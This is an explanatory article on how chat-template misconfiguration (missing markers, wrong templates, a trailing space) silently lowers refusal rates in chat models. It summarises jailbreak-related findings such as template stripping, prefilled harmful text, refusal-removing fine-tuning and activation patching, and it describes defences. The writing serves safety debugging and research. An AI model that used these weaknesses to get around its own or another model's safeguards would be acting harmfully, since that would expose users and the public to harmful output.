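# How deployment misconfiguration silently removes safety behaviour from fine-tuned models

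## How a conversation reaches a model, and where the process can go wrong

A chat assistant that runs on a large language model normally declines some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. The model's developer trains it to do this using text in a particular format. Other people then deploy the model. For example, a shop adds it to its website, or a hospital trains it further on medical questions. Their software turns each conversation into input for the model. If the software uses a different format from the one used in training, the model may still write well but refuse less often. This is an integration error, a mistake in how software connects to a model. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It is a silent failure if it raises no warning and the output looks normal.

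### How a model learns to refuse

Development starts with training a base model to continue text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of models with downloadable weights, describes this stage as next-token prediction. Developers convert a large body of text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and train the model to predict each next token. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, because both patterns occur in its training text. Base models "have no prompt format", according to *Welcome Llama 3* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains widely used software for running them.

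Fine-tuning, a second round of training on a smaller set of examples, turns the base model into a chat model. The examples are conversations in a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. The model needs separate examples to learn to refuse harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) documents this for a small Brazilian-Portuguese model of 1.7 billion weights. After fine-tuning on 291,223 general examples, the model refused only about 1–3% of 218 harmful test requests. The team then trained it on 1,539 examples of refusal, mixed with about 2,000 examples of helpful answers so that it would not learn to refuse everything. After that, it refused 97.2% of the same requests. The added examples all used the same layout as the earlier training: a fixed Portuguese preamble, a heading for the instruction and a heading for the response.

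Anyone with a model's weights, or access to a fine-tuning service, can train the model further on their own data. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat on grade-school maths problems. Whoever fine-tunes a model chooses a training template, which formats the new examples, and a serving template, which formats users' questions to the finished model.

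### One conversation, step by step

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* breaks down a two-message conversation for Llama 3. The first message, "You are a helpful AI assistant for travel tips and recommendations", is a system prompt, meaning instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. The second, "What can you help me with?", comes from the user. A safety prompt, which is a system prompt or part of one with an instruction to avoid harm, would reach the model the same way as the travel instruction.

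The application starts with a list of messages, each labelled with a role: "system", "user" or, for the model's own replies, "assistant". Meta's *Llama 3.1* adds a fourth role for the output of tools such as web search.

The chat template, usually a small program shipped with the model, then joins the list into one text. It inserts special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary items that mark structure. In Llama 3's format, the text opens with a start-of-text marker, followed by the word "system" between two special tokens, a blank line, the travel instruction and an end-of-turn marker. The user's question is wrapped the same way, under the label "user". The label "assistant" comes last, with no message after it. It opens the model's turn, because a reply always followed this label in the training conversations. The fixed tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply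 make up the template region. Line breaks are also part of the format, and Meta asks developers to keep them in *model cards and prompt formats*.

A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. For gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released with downloadable weights, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, some reserved for the chat format. A marker in the right vocabulary is a single token with a single function, but a tokeniser whose vocabulary lacks that token splits the marker into brackets and letters, like any other text.

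The numbers must also fit within the model's input limit, which is 4,096 tokens for Manacá and 131,072 for gpt-oss. The travel conversation takes up a few dozen tokens, but a long conversation can exceed the limit, and then some program has to shorten it. From this input, the model generates tokens until it produces an end-of-turn marker, and the application shows the user the text generated before that marker.

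### The same conversation, wrongly assembled

| Version | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | Start marker; system label, travel instruction, end of turn; user label, question, end of turn; assistant label |
| No template | The question as bare text, perhaps with the travel instruction run in front of it |
| Another model's template | Both messages, wrapped in markers that had no such role in this model's training |
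| Doubled start token | Two start markers, then the rest as it should be |
| Missing start token | The correct text from the system label onwards |
| Missing turn marker | The correct text without the assistant label at the end |
| Dropped system prompt | Start marker; user label, question, end of turn; assistant label |
| Truncated beginning | The tail end of the travel instruction and what follows, or the question alone |

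Leaving out the template gives a chat model input in the form meant for a base model, which in Meta's format is a start marker followed by plain text. Picking the wrong template is also easy, because closely related models can use different ones. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two chat models made from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different markers. Formats also change between versions of a company's models. The Llama 2 page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows a pair of instruction markers around each user message. Llama 3 replaced these with role labels, and the Llama 4 page renames the tokens around those labels. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps the old formatting code will therefore use the wrong template.

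The start token is doubled when the template and the tokeniser both add one. Some tokenisers do this automatically, so a developer who formats the text first and tokenises it in a separate step has to switch the automatic token off. If it is switched off for text that never went through the template, there is no start token. The turn marker is also a setting in Hugging Face's library, and it should be off for training and on for answering. Without the marker, the model may continue writing the user's message. Hugging Face lists Llama in its documentation as a family that has no such marker. That is true of Llama 2 but not Llama 3, so a developer who follows the documentation could get this wrong.

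A dropped system prompt is harder to catch than the other errors because the remaining prompt is still valid. Meta describes the system message as optional, so a program that checks only the format won't detect that it's missing. Truncation can also drop the system prompt later in a conversation, because software that cuts the oldest text first removes the start marker and the system prompt before anything else.

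Some faults can occur even when every marker is in place. Menezes and colleagues tell users to copy Manacá's preamble word for word, because even a synonym departs from the text the model was trained on. gpt-oss gives instructions under the system label priority over those under the user label, so a safety prompt placed under the user label loses that priority.

### Why nothing looks broken

"All causal LMs, whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens," Hugging Face writes, which is why these errors are silent. A conventional program often stops with an error when its input has the wrong structure, but a language model computes a probability for every possible next token whatever came before, so malformed input doesn't stop it.

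Using the wrong chat template sometimes disrupts the output so badly that anyone would notice, which is better than a silent failure. Menezes and colleagues put harmless questions to an intermediate version of Manacá in three templates that belong to other model families. The model answered a question about photosynthesis by discussing a photograph, and its answer to one about Brazilian states drifted into computer hardware. The average probability that it assigned to its own tokens fell from 0.656 to 0.347. The test used only four questions and a small model whose vocabulary lacked the other families' markers.

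Missing markers are worrying when the model still follows requests without them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the markers from the input of an unmodified 3-billion-weight Llama model raised its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 12% to 35%. An answer can hardly count as harmful unless it addresses the request, so the model was still following requests.

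Developers' usual checks would miss this. In lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing tool, the chat template and the system prompt are optional command-line settings, and the worked example in its *chat templates* documentation runs MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. A model could keep its score on such an exam and lose much of its refusal behaviour, because the exam does not test for it. Trying a few ordinary questions by hand does not test for it either. Hugging Face warns of "drastically worse performance" with the wrong markers, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* page warns that the model "will not work correctly" outside its own format, but neither warning mentions refusal.

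### The harmful-response rate

To see the loss, a tester needs harmful requests and a way to score the answers. The harmful-response rate is the share of those requests that the model answers harmfully. Papers often call it the attack success rate (ASR), even when the requests are plain questions with no trick in them. In a slightly simplified version of the formula from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*,

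$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(x_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the *N* requests, *f* is the model, and *c* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Eleven harmful answers to 400 requests make a rate of 2.75%. Lower is safer.

The function *c* is usually another language model, called the judge. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a judge to count any clear attempt to comply as harmful, even a malicious program full of bugs, because the rate should measure refusal rather than skill. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) uses a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4, which is given the request and the answer and told to choose between "harmful" and "safe". Refusals, warnings and general information without usable detail count as safe. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s towards their rate.

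Such choices can change the measured rate considerably. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge the same answers under twelve differently worded instructions. DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Requests for copyrighted text caused most of the disagreement: their rate varied by 39.6 points, and no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Rates for requests about weapons or crime are therefore less sensitive to the wording of the instructions than the overall rate suggests.

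Formatting faults can also produce broken answers, which judges assess poorly. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested answers that promise a step-by-step guide and then stop. One judge gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, although the judge's instructions classed them as harmless. Garbled text can instead lower the measured harm rate. Budathoki and colleagues caution, about one of their own experiments, that a lower rate is not a gain in safety if the model has become incoherent.

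Judges also fail silently. In one of the Manacá tests, the judge, a Claude model, declined to score two of the six safety questions regardless of the answer, so the reported average covered only the other four. Reading answers by hand is a useful check when few are in doubt. An automatic count classed 6 of the final model's 218 answers as failures to refuse, but when the team read them, it found only one that was actually harmful.

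The most reliable comparisons keep the requests and the judge fixed and change only the format. Budathoki and colleagues used three judges across four benchmarks, so their rates can be compared only within a benchmark.

### Three causes of lost safety

When a deployed model refuses less often than expected from its developer's tests, an integration error may be the cause. In that case, the weights still contain the refusal training, and correcting the input restores the behaviour.

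Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal when the formatting is correct and the training data contains nothing harmful. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on maths problems and used the same minimal template throughout. The model's maths score rose from 20% to 33%, but its harmful-response rate also rose, from 2.75% to 11%.

Or someone may have removed the refusals on purpose. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access.

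Running the deployed weights with the developer's reference format helps to distinguish an input problem from changed weights. If the model starts refusing again, the input was at fault. If it does not, the weights have probably changed, though the refusal rate alone is not enough to tell whether the change was intended. The two causes can also overlap, since Lyu and colleagues found that the loss of safety behaviour after fine-tuning depends heavily on the combination of training and serving templates.

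### Who performs which step

A customer of a closed service, which keeps its model weights private, sends a list of messages with role labels. The service applies the template, adds the start and turn markers and tokenises the result, so the customer can't make most of the errors in the table. The customer can still forget the system prompt or remove it when cutting old messages. The provider may also run protections outside the model, such as input and output filters. OpenAI notes that developers who use gpt-oss will in some contexts have to build extra safeguards to match those in its own service.

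Whoever runs an open-weights model is responsible for every step, though ready-made tools do much of the work. OpenAI (2025) says in the notes to its formatting library for gpt-oss that people who use the model through an API or a provider such as Ollama or vLLM need not worry about the format, but those who write their own serving software must produce it themselves. The ready-made tools depend on the template file that comes with the model. Meta put the format changes for Llama 3.1 into the tokeniser files on Hugging Face, so a developer who upgrades there gets them automatically. Manacá comes with no template file, and a developer who calls the standard formatting function without supplying one gets the wrong format by default.

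## What happens to refusal when parts of the chat template are missing

A chat model usually refuses less often when its input lacks some or all of the chat template, but how much less varies widely between models. In September 2026, Budathoki and colleagues removed different parts of the template from the input of three small chat models and counted the harmful answers each time. They were mainly studying distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, but they used the original models as a baseline, and those results show the effect of an integration error alone.

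### Removing one part at a time

The three models are the instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, which have two to three billion weights each. The team took 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, and had another language model write five requests for each, 1,600 in all. HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, scored the answers.

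Each model received the same requests in five forms. The first used the full template. The second omitted the tokens that mark the start of the text and the end of a turn, and the third omitted the role markers, which identify the user's and the assistant's turns. The fourth was plain text with no special tokens. It began with an instruction to write a response that completes the request, followed by the request under the heading "Instruction" and then an empty "Response" heading. The fifth was the request alone.

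| Input | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full chat template | 12.18% | 11.56% | 17.69% |
| No start or end tokens | 16.38% | 15.69% | 32.44% |
| No role markers | 22.31% | 17.81% | 48.75% |
| Plain-text headings | 35.44% | 17.75% | 33.94% |
| Bare request | 35.69% | 14.50% | 32.13% |

A developer could produce any of these forms by mistake. Someone who assembles the text by hand can forget a boundary token or a role label, and someone who passes the user's question straight to the model's text-completion function sends the bare request. Plain headings are the correct format for some models, including Manacá, so code written for one of those models would produce something like the fourth row.

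Llama's rate of harmful answers rose as more of the template went missing, and with the bare request it was almost three times the rate with the full template. Gemma changed much less, with a rate only three percentage points higher for the bare request than for the full template, or 47 more harmful answers out of 1,600.

A difference that small could be chance. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers, so each probably comes from a single run. The five requests for each behaviour are also similar to one another. If a model always treated all five alike, the test would amount to 320 independent requests, and the margin of error on a difference between two of Gemma's rates would be about five percentage points. Still, Gemma's rate was higher with all four altered formats than with the full template, so a small real effect is more likely than none. The changes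 in Llama and Qwen are far larger than that margin.

Without role markers, Qwen answered 780 of the 1,600 requests harmfully, compared with 283 under the full template and 514 when it received the bare request. A partial template was therefore considerably worse for this model than no template. Gemma's rates fall in the same order, though the gap is too small to rely on. A developer who tests only with the full template and with no template would miss Qwen's worst case. Someone debugging a deployment may also see a few special tokens in the logs and conclude that the template is working.

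No single token accounts for the loss of refusals. Removing the start and end tokens nearly doubled Qwen's rate but raised the other two models' rates by only about four points each. All three models did worse without role markers than without start and end tokens, but for Llama, removing the role markers explains less than half of the rise seen with the bare request.

The removals also differ slightly between model families. Llama's and Gemma's formats begin with a start-of-text token, while Qwen's begins with a turn marker. Qwen's template also includes a short default system prompt that introduces the model as a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. The bare request omits this prompt too, which may explain some of Qwen's change in that row.

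### Loss of refusal and loss of quality

Garbled answers can lower the measured rate, so Gemma's low figures do not by themselves show that it kept refusing.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested two of the same models on a harmless task, screening CVs. Without the chat template, the validity score for the models' judgements fell from 0.551 to 0.321 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.576 to 0.287 for Gemma-2-2B. The score for the larger Llama-3.1-8B fell less, from 0.781 to 0.622. A missing template therefore damages ordinary work as well as refusal, and Gemma's modest rate with the bare request may partly reflect poorer answers.

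The same explanation doesn't work for Llama-3.2-3B. Its validity score on CVs fell by about two-fifths, yet it gave nearly three times as many harmful answers on HarmBench. If anything, the drop in general ability should have reduced that number.

Template errors are also not always silent. A team that measured the quality of its CV screening before and after the error would have seen a large drop.

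### A second benchmark and its judge

Budathoki and colleagues repeated the comparison on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. When plain-text headings replaced the full template, Llama's rate rose from 26.72% to 35.15%, Gemma's from 16.04% to 19.92% and Qwen's from 36.29% to 44.92%. Gemma again changed least. The increases were roughly four to nine points, compared with six to 23 for the same change on HarmBench.

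The choice of requests may be part of the reason. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, includes categories such as legal advice, which most models answer even with a correct template. This raises the starting rate, so there are fewer refusals to lose. The scoring also makes a large increase less likely, because an answer counts as harmful only if its content helps with the request, and nonsense counts as a refusal. If plain-text headings made some answers incoherent, those answers lowered the measured rate.

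The judges differ in accuracy. *SORRY-Bench* compared automated judges on 4,400 model responses, drawn from 7,040 that six of its authors had labelled by hand. It measured each judge's agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The benchmark's own judge, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored 81. HarmBench's judge scored 52.5. It recognised 97% of the responses that people had labelled as refusals, but only 49% of those they had labelled as helping with the request.

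If HarmBench's judge makes similar mistakes on its own benchmark, the table above understates both the rates and the gaps between formats. The 49% figure does not transfer directly, because the two benchmarks define harmful differently. But it makes an over-strict judge a less likely explanation for the effect, and the increase appeared in all three models under two judges with different weaknesses.

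*SORRY-Bench* had already tested the effect of missing format tokens. Leaving them out raised the compliance rate by 7 to 30 points in Llama 2 and Gemma models, while Llama 3 models "remain robust". This seems to conflict with the later result for Llama-3.2-3B, which belongs to the same broad family and lost refusals on the same benchmark. However, the two tests used different model versions and different template edits. The plain-text format in the later test adds an instruction to complete the request, which may itself encourage compliance. Whatever the reason, a model's family is a poor guide to how it will behave without its template, so developers need to test the exact model they use.

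### One extra space

The best-known early example involved an addition to the template. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) report that an error in another experiment added a single space to the end of the template for Vicuna-7B, an open-weights chat model. The model began to answer requests that it normally refused. The team then deliberately added the space to the templates of eight models of similar size and tested them on 100 requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful instructions.

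| Model | Correct template | One extra space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The paper counts six of the eight models as affected. The evidence is strong for four of them. It is weaker for Falcon, which already answered most of the requests, and for MPT, where a rise of six points means little with 100 requests and a rough judge.

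The judge was rough because it only searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every answer without one as harmful, including gibberish and some refusals in other languages. The first authors read 80 of the outputs themselves and agreed with the automatic label for 74. *SORRY-Bench* reports a less favourable result for the method, a kappa of only 37, on its own, more varied requests. Such errors could account for several percentage points, but not for a change from 3% to 100%.

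In Vicuna-7B, a space affected the rate only at the very end of the template, just before the model produces its first token. The rate stayed at 3% with a space at the start of the template or just before or after the user's message, and doubling the spaces between the parts of the template had no effect either. A stray space at the end of the template is easy to leave and hard to see.

Lin and colleagues traced the effect to tokenisation. In English, nearly every space comes before a word, so tokenisers store the space and the word, or the first part of it, as one token. A space on its own is therefore a rare token that appears mostly in special contexts. The team tokenised 10,000 samples of web text to identify those contexts. In the published version of the paper, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) report that a number followed the lone space at least 96% of the time for five of the six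 tokenisers, and 53% of the time for Falcon's.

A lone space at the end of the prompt therefore makes a number a likely next token. Numbers often open lists, and a model that has produced "1." has started an answer, which later tokens tend to continue. Lists are a familiar format for these models, appearing in about 27% of a public collection of 365,184 chatbot replies with the refusals filtered out.

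The models' first tokens only partly fit this account. With the correct template, no model began a reply with a number. With the extra space, Guanaco did so for 98% of requests, Mistral for 97% and Vicuna for 82%. ChatGLM never did, yet its harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 62%, so some other change in its predictions must have been responsible.

Llama 2 seems to have been protected by a pattern learned in fine-tuning. It normally begins every reply with a space, and when the template already ended in one, it continued with a word. The original Llama also began its replies with a space, but when the template ended in an extra one, it produced another, and its rate rose from 1% to 92%. To test this explanation, the team fine-tuned Vicuna-7B twice on the same 1,000 examples, once with a space added to the start of each and once without. When the stray space was present, the version trained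 with added spaces had a rate of 23%, compared with 99% for the other version. The version trained with added spaces remained vulnerable to other stray characters, so the protection was specific to the fault included in its training.

The extra space barely affected ordinary performance, unlike a missing template. Mistral-7B's score on grade-school maths fell from 38.67% to 36.32% under strict marking, while its harmful-response rate rose by 37 percentage points.

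Lin and colleagues also tested each model with templates written for the others, to imitate an engineer who replaces the model but forgets to replace the template. Most models answered more harmful requests than they did with their own template, with Mistral as the exception. Such mistakes were hard to avoid at the time, because only four of the eight models had a paper that described the template used in fine-tuning, and only five came with a template configuration on Hugging Face.

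These rates come from models that date from 2023 and 2024, which few people would choose for a new product, but the comparison with missing tokens is still useful. The extra space had no effect on Llama 2, yet it was among the models that refused less often in the *SORRY-Bench* test when their format tokens were missing. Passing a test for one formatting fault is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle another.

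### Larger and newer models

Lin and colleagues found that the extra space also affected some larger models. It raised the rate from 22% to 79% in Mixtral-8x7B and from 0% to 37% in Qwen2-72B, which has more than twenty times as many weights as the Qwen model in the token-removal experiment. Among the 13-billion-weight models, the rate rose from 1% to 72% in Vicuna and from 12% to 93% in Guanaco, but stayed at 0% in Llama 2.

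The team also tested two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through a feature that lets a customer supply the beginning of the model's reply. With the space added, Claude's rate stayed at 0% and GPT-3.5's fell from 19% to 15%. Some other single characters did raise the rates, so these models were also sensitive to the end of the prompt.

There is little evidence on newer models, and it is indirect. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied harmful requests that break off mid-sentence, rather than prompts with missing template parts. Every model they tested gave harmful answers more often to incomplete requests than to complete ones, but the more recent models gave fewer harmful answers to both.

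A change in how developers train base models may be part of the reason. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested several models on 200 harmful requests before and after instruction tuning. Llama-3.1-8B refused 47.5% before tuning and 96% after, while Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% before and 100% after. The paper suggests that recent base models may learn safety behaviour during pretraining, because developers filter the data or add examples about safety.

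Refusal learned that early, from text in many formats, should depend less on the markers of one chat template. If so, the results for Llama-3.2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, all released in 2024, may overstate the effect of a missing template on some current models. But in the same comparison, Ministral refused only 29.5% of the requests before tuning. Most of such a model's refusals still come from instruction tuning, so a missing template could remove more of them if they depend on the format used there.

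## Why refusal depends on the template tokens

In several chat models, much of the computation that leads to a refusal happens at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. Researchers found this by editing the numbers inside the models and checking whether the refusals disappeared. Nearly all of their experiments used correctly formatted prompts, so applying the results to integration errors requires further inference.

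A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activation, and updates the list layer by layer. Components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight and bring in information from it in proportion to that weight. Information moves only forwards through the text, so the markers before the user's message hold nothing about the request, but the tokens of the template region, which come after the message, can. The last of these matters most, because the model computes the first token of its reply from that token's activation.

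### Testing the template region

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025), Leong, Yin and colleagues proposed that safety training takes a shortcut. In their account, because the same few template tokens come before every reply, the model learns to gather signs of harm there and to rely on them when it starts to answer. The researchers call this template-anchored safety alignment.

Text repeated throughout training can influence refusal even if its wording has nothing to do with safety. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a model trained on safety explanations that all began with "Thank you for asking!" wrongly refused more harmless requests than a model trained on the same explanations without the greeting. Unlike that greeting, a chat template also comes before helpful replies, so refusal has to depend on both the template and the content of the request.

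Leong and colleagues studied six models: Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and measured where each attention head looked from the last token of the prompt. For a region *R*, either the user's message or the template region, the shift is

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

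where *α* is the average share of the head's attention that falls on the region. Across the models, harmful requests tended to move attention away from the message and towards the template. One head in Llama-3-8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the label "assistant" when the request was harmful.

Llama-2 fits the pattern poorly. Its heads shifted an average of 0.178 of their attention away from the message, but only 0.025 went to the template region. Another 0.150 went to the first token of the text, which cannot contain anything about the request. Leong and colleagues suggest that heads attend to this token when they have nothing useful to retrieve.

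Attention patterns are only correlational evidence, since a head can attend to a token without affecting the answer. The team therefore also used activation patching to change what the heads retrieved. They first built a compliance score from the difference between the model's average final activations for harmless and harmful requests. The score distinguished the two with 98.7% accuracy. Then they ran a harmful request and replaced what the heads retrieved from one region with information from a harmless request.

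Replacing the template region's information in a few attention heads moved the score a long way towards compliance. Replacing the message's information had little effect, and in most models a large gap remained however many heads the team patched. This is causal evidence that, although the signs of harm must originally come from the message, the model mostly gets them from the template tokens by the time it begins its reply.

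The team also patched the template region while the models wrote full answers to HarmBench requests. The models' compliance rates were similar to or higher than those under three published jailbreak methods, and considerably higher for the two Llama-3 models.

Patching differs from an integration error that leaves out the template, though, because it supplies false information, taken from a different, harmless request. Some of that information appeared in the output, where one harmful answer opened with "A simple math problem!" The patching results show that the region's contents control refusal when the region is present. When it is absent, the last token may attend directly to the message, or other tokens may control refusal instead.

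Other tokens may also be able to carry the harm signal. In a small case study on Gemma-2-2B, Leong and colleagues ended the user's message with a quotation mark, which carried the signal in the middle layers much as the template tokens did. Of the models Budathoki and colleagues tested without their templates, Gemma-2-2B also lost the fewest refusals. Perhaps it can use whatever tokens come last, but the case study covered only one pair of prompts, which is too little evidence to be sure.

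### Detaching the safety check from the template

If refusal depends on one short stretch of text, a check that keeps working during the reply should be more robust. Leong and colleagues built one by reusing a direction *d* in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests at the template tokens. They found that directions from the middle layers also recognised harmful text in the model's own answers. At each new token, their method applies the rule

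$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d \quad \text{if } x \cdot d > \lambda$$

where *x* is the token's activation in the chosen layer, *λ* is a threshold and *α* sets the strength of the correction. When the reply starts to look harmful, the rule strengthens the harm signal, which makes the model more likely to break off and refuse. The team tested it on two models against three jailbreak methods.

| Model | Jailbreak method | Success rate without the rule | With the rule |
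| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These reductions are large, but the method doesn't change the weights, so the shortcut remains in the model. Leong and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and caution that some aligned models may not have the problem. The method has an advantage for integration errors because it monitors the reply, which exists whatever the prompt's format. But its direction and threshold come from correctly formatted conversations, and a faulty prompt could shift the activations enough to make the threshold wrong.

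### Inserting the assistant header again

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that the template tokens, which they call the assistant header, carry a harm signal well beyond the start of the reply. If software inserts the header again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often stops and refuses.

To locate the signal, they took 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, and sampled each reply every 25 tokens up to a length of 500. At each point they inserted the header and recorded the activation of one of its tokens. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. On conversations not used in training, the probe was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. A probe on the last token the model had written was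 consistently less accurate.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the role label "assistant" often gave the clearest signal of any header token, and inserting that label alone worked far better than inserting a line break.

A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. The probe results are also weaker evidence about the first word of the reply than about later ones, because the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped heavily right after the prompt and separated only as the reply grew longer.

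Putting the header back gives causal evidence about whether refusal depends on it. Every 100 tokens or so, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the software shows the refusal to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original reply continues. A faster version skips the trial reply and applies the probe to the inserted header.

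Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on replies that already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. Across four benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B alone refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time. With the header inserted, it refused 79% to 94% of the time, and the probe stopped at least 99.7% of the replies. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, the probe wrongly flagged only 0.4%.

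The signal also survived fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. After 1,000 steps, the probe still stopped over 99% of replies that began with 100 harmful tokens. So a fine-tuned model that has begun to answer harmful requests may still detect that they are harmful.

### Would this defence survive a formatting error?

Whether the defence works with a faulty template depends on where it gets its header. If the serving software omits the assistant label at the start of the reply, but the defence inserts the correct tokens by their vocabulary numbers, the first check restores the missing label. The defence would then probably still work, since it can recover refusals even after hundreds of tokens of harmful text. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues tested it against harmful text placed in the reply, jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning, but not with a faulty template.

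A defence that builds its header from the same template file or tokeniser as the rest of the system would have the same error. If the markers belonged to another model family, the defence would insert text that had no special role in the model's training. The version that checks for a refusal might then detect none and let the reply continue. The probe version would apply its weights to the activation of the wrong token, so its output could be meaningless even though the logs still recorded a check every few tokens.

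Some partial template errors should weaken refusal less. The label "assistant" is an ordinary word in Llama 3's format, so it can remain intact when an error breaks the special tokens around it, and the label alone carried much of the refusal signal.

The defence is part of the serving software, and Zhang and colleagues consider it realistic only where an operator controls that software. A developer who writes their own serving code and gets the template wrong would have the defence only if they knew about it and installed it. The probe version also needs access to the model's activations, which many hosted services do not provide.

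### The first few words of the reply

The template region comes just before the opening of the reply, which is the part that safety training changes most. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for this pattern and credits several other groups with similar observations.

They compared aligned chat models with their base models by giving both the same harmful request *x* and the first tokens of a harmful answer *y*. At each position *k*, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

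$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *π* is the probability a model assigns to it. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

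Another experiment shows why such a small change is enough. Qi and colleagues made the base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only has to make that opening likely.

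Nothing in the usual training extends the change beyond the opening of a reply. People who write example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginnings that would be penalised.

This helps explain the effect of small template faults. The last token of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply, which is where most of the safety training took effect. The stray space that Lin and colleagues studied was the last token of the prompt, and it made several models start their replies with a number instead of an apology.

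Later work confirmed this pattern but also qualified it. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses 50 harmful requests. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". Zhang and colleagues found that starting a reply with 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in newer models such as gpt-oss. Models trained to refuse partway through an answer kept refusing after longer stretches of harmful text, but their refusal rate still fell to about 40% after 500 tokens.

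However, "shallow" describes models' output better than their internal computation. The header probe could detect harm thousands of tokens into a reply, long after the model had stopped refusing.

### The refusal direction

Much of this research summarises refusal as a direction in the space of activations. At layer *ℓ*, the refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

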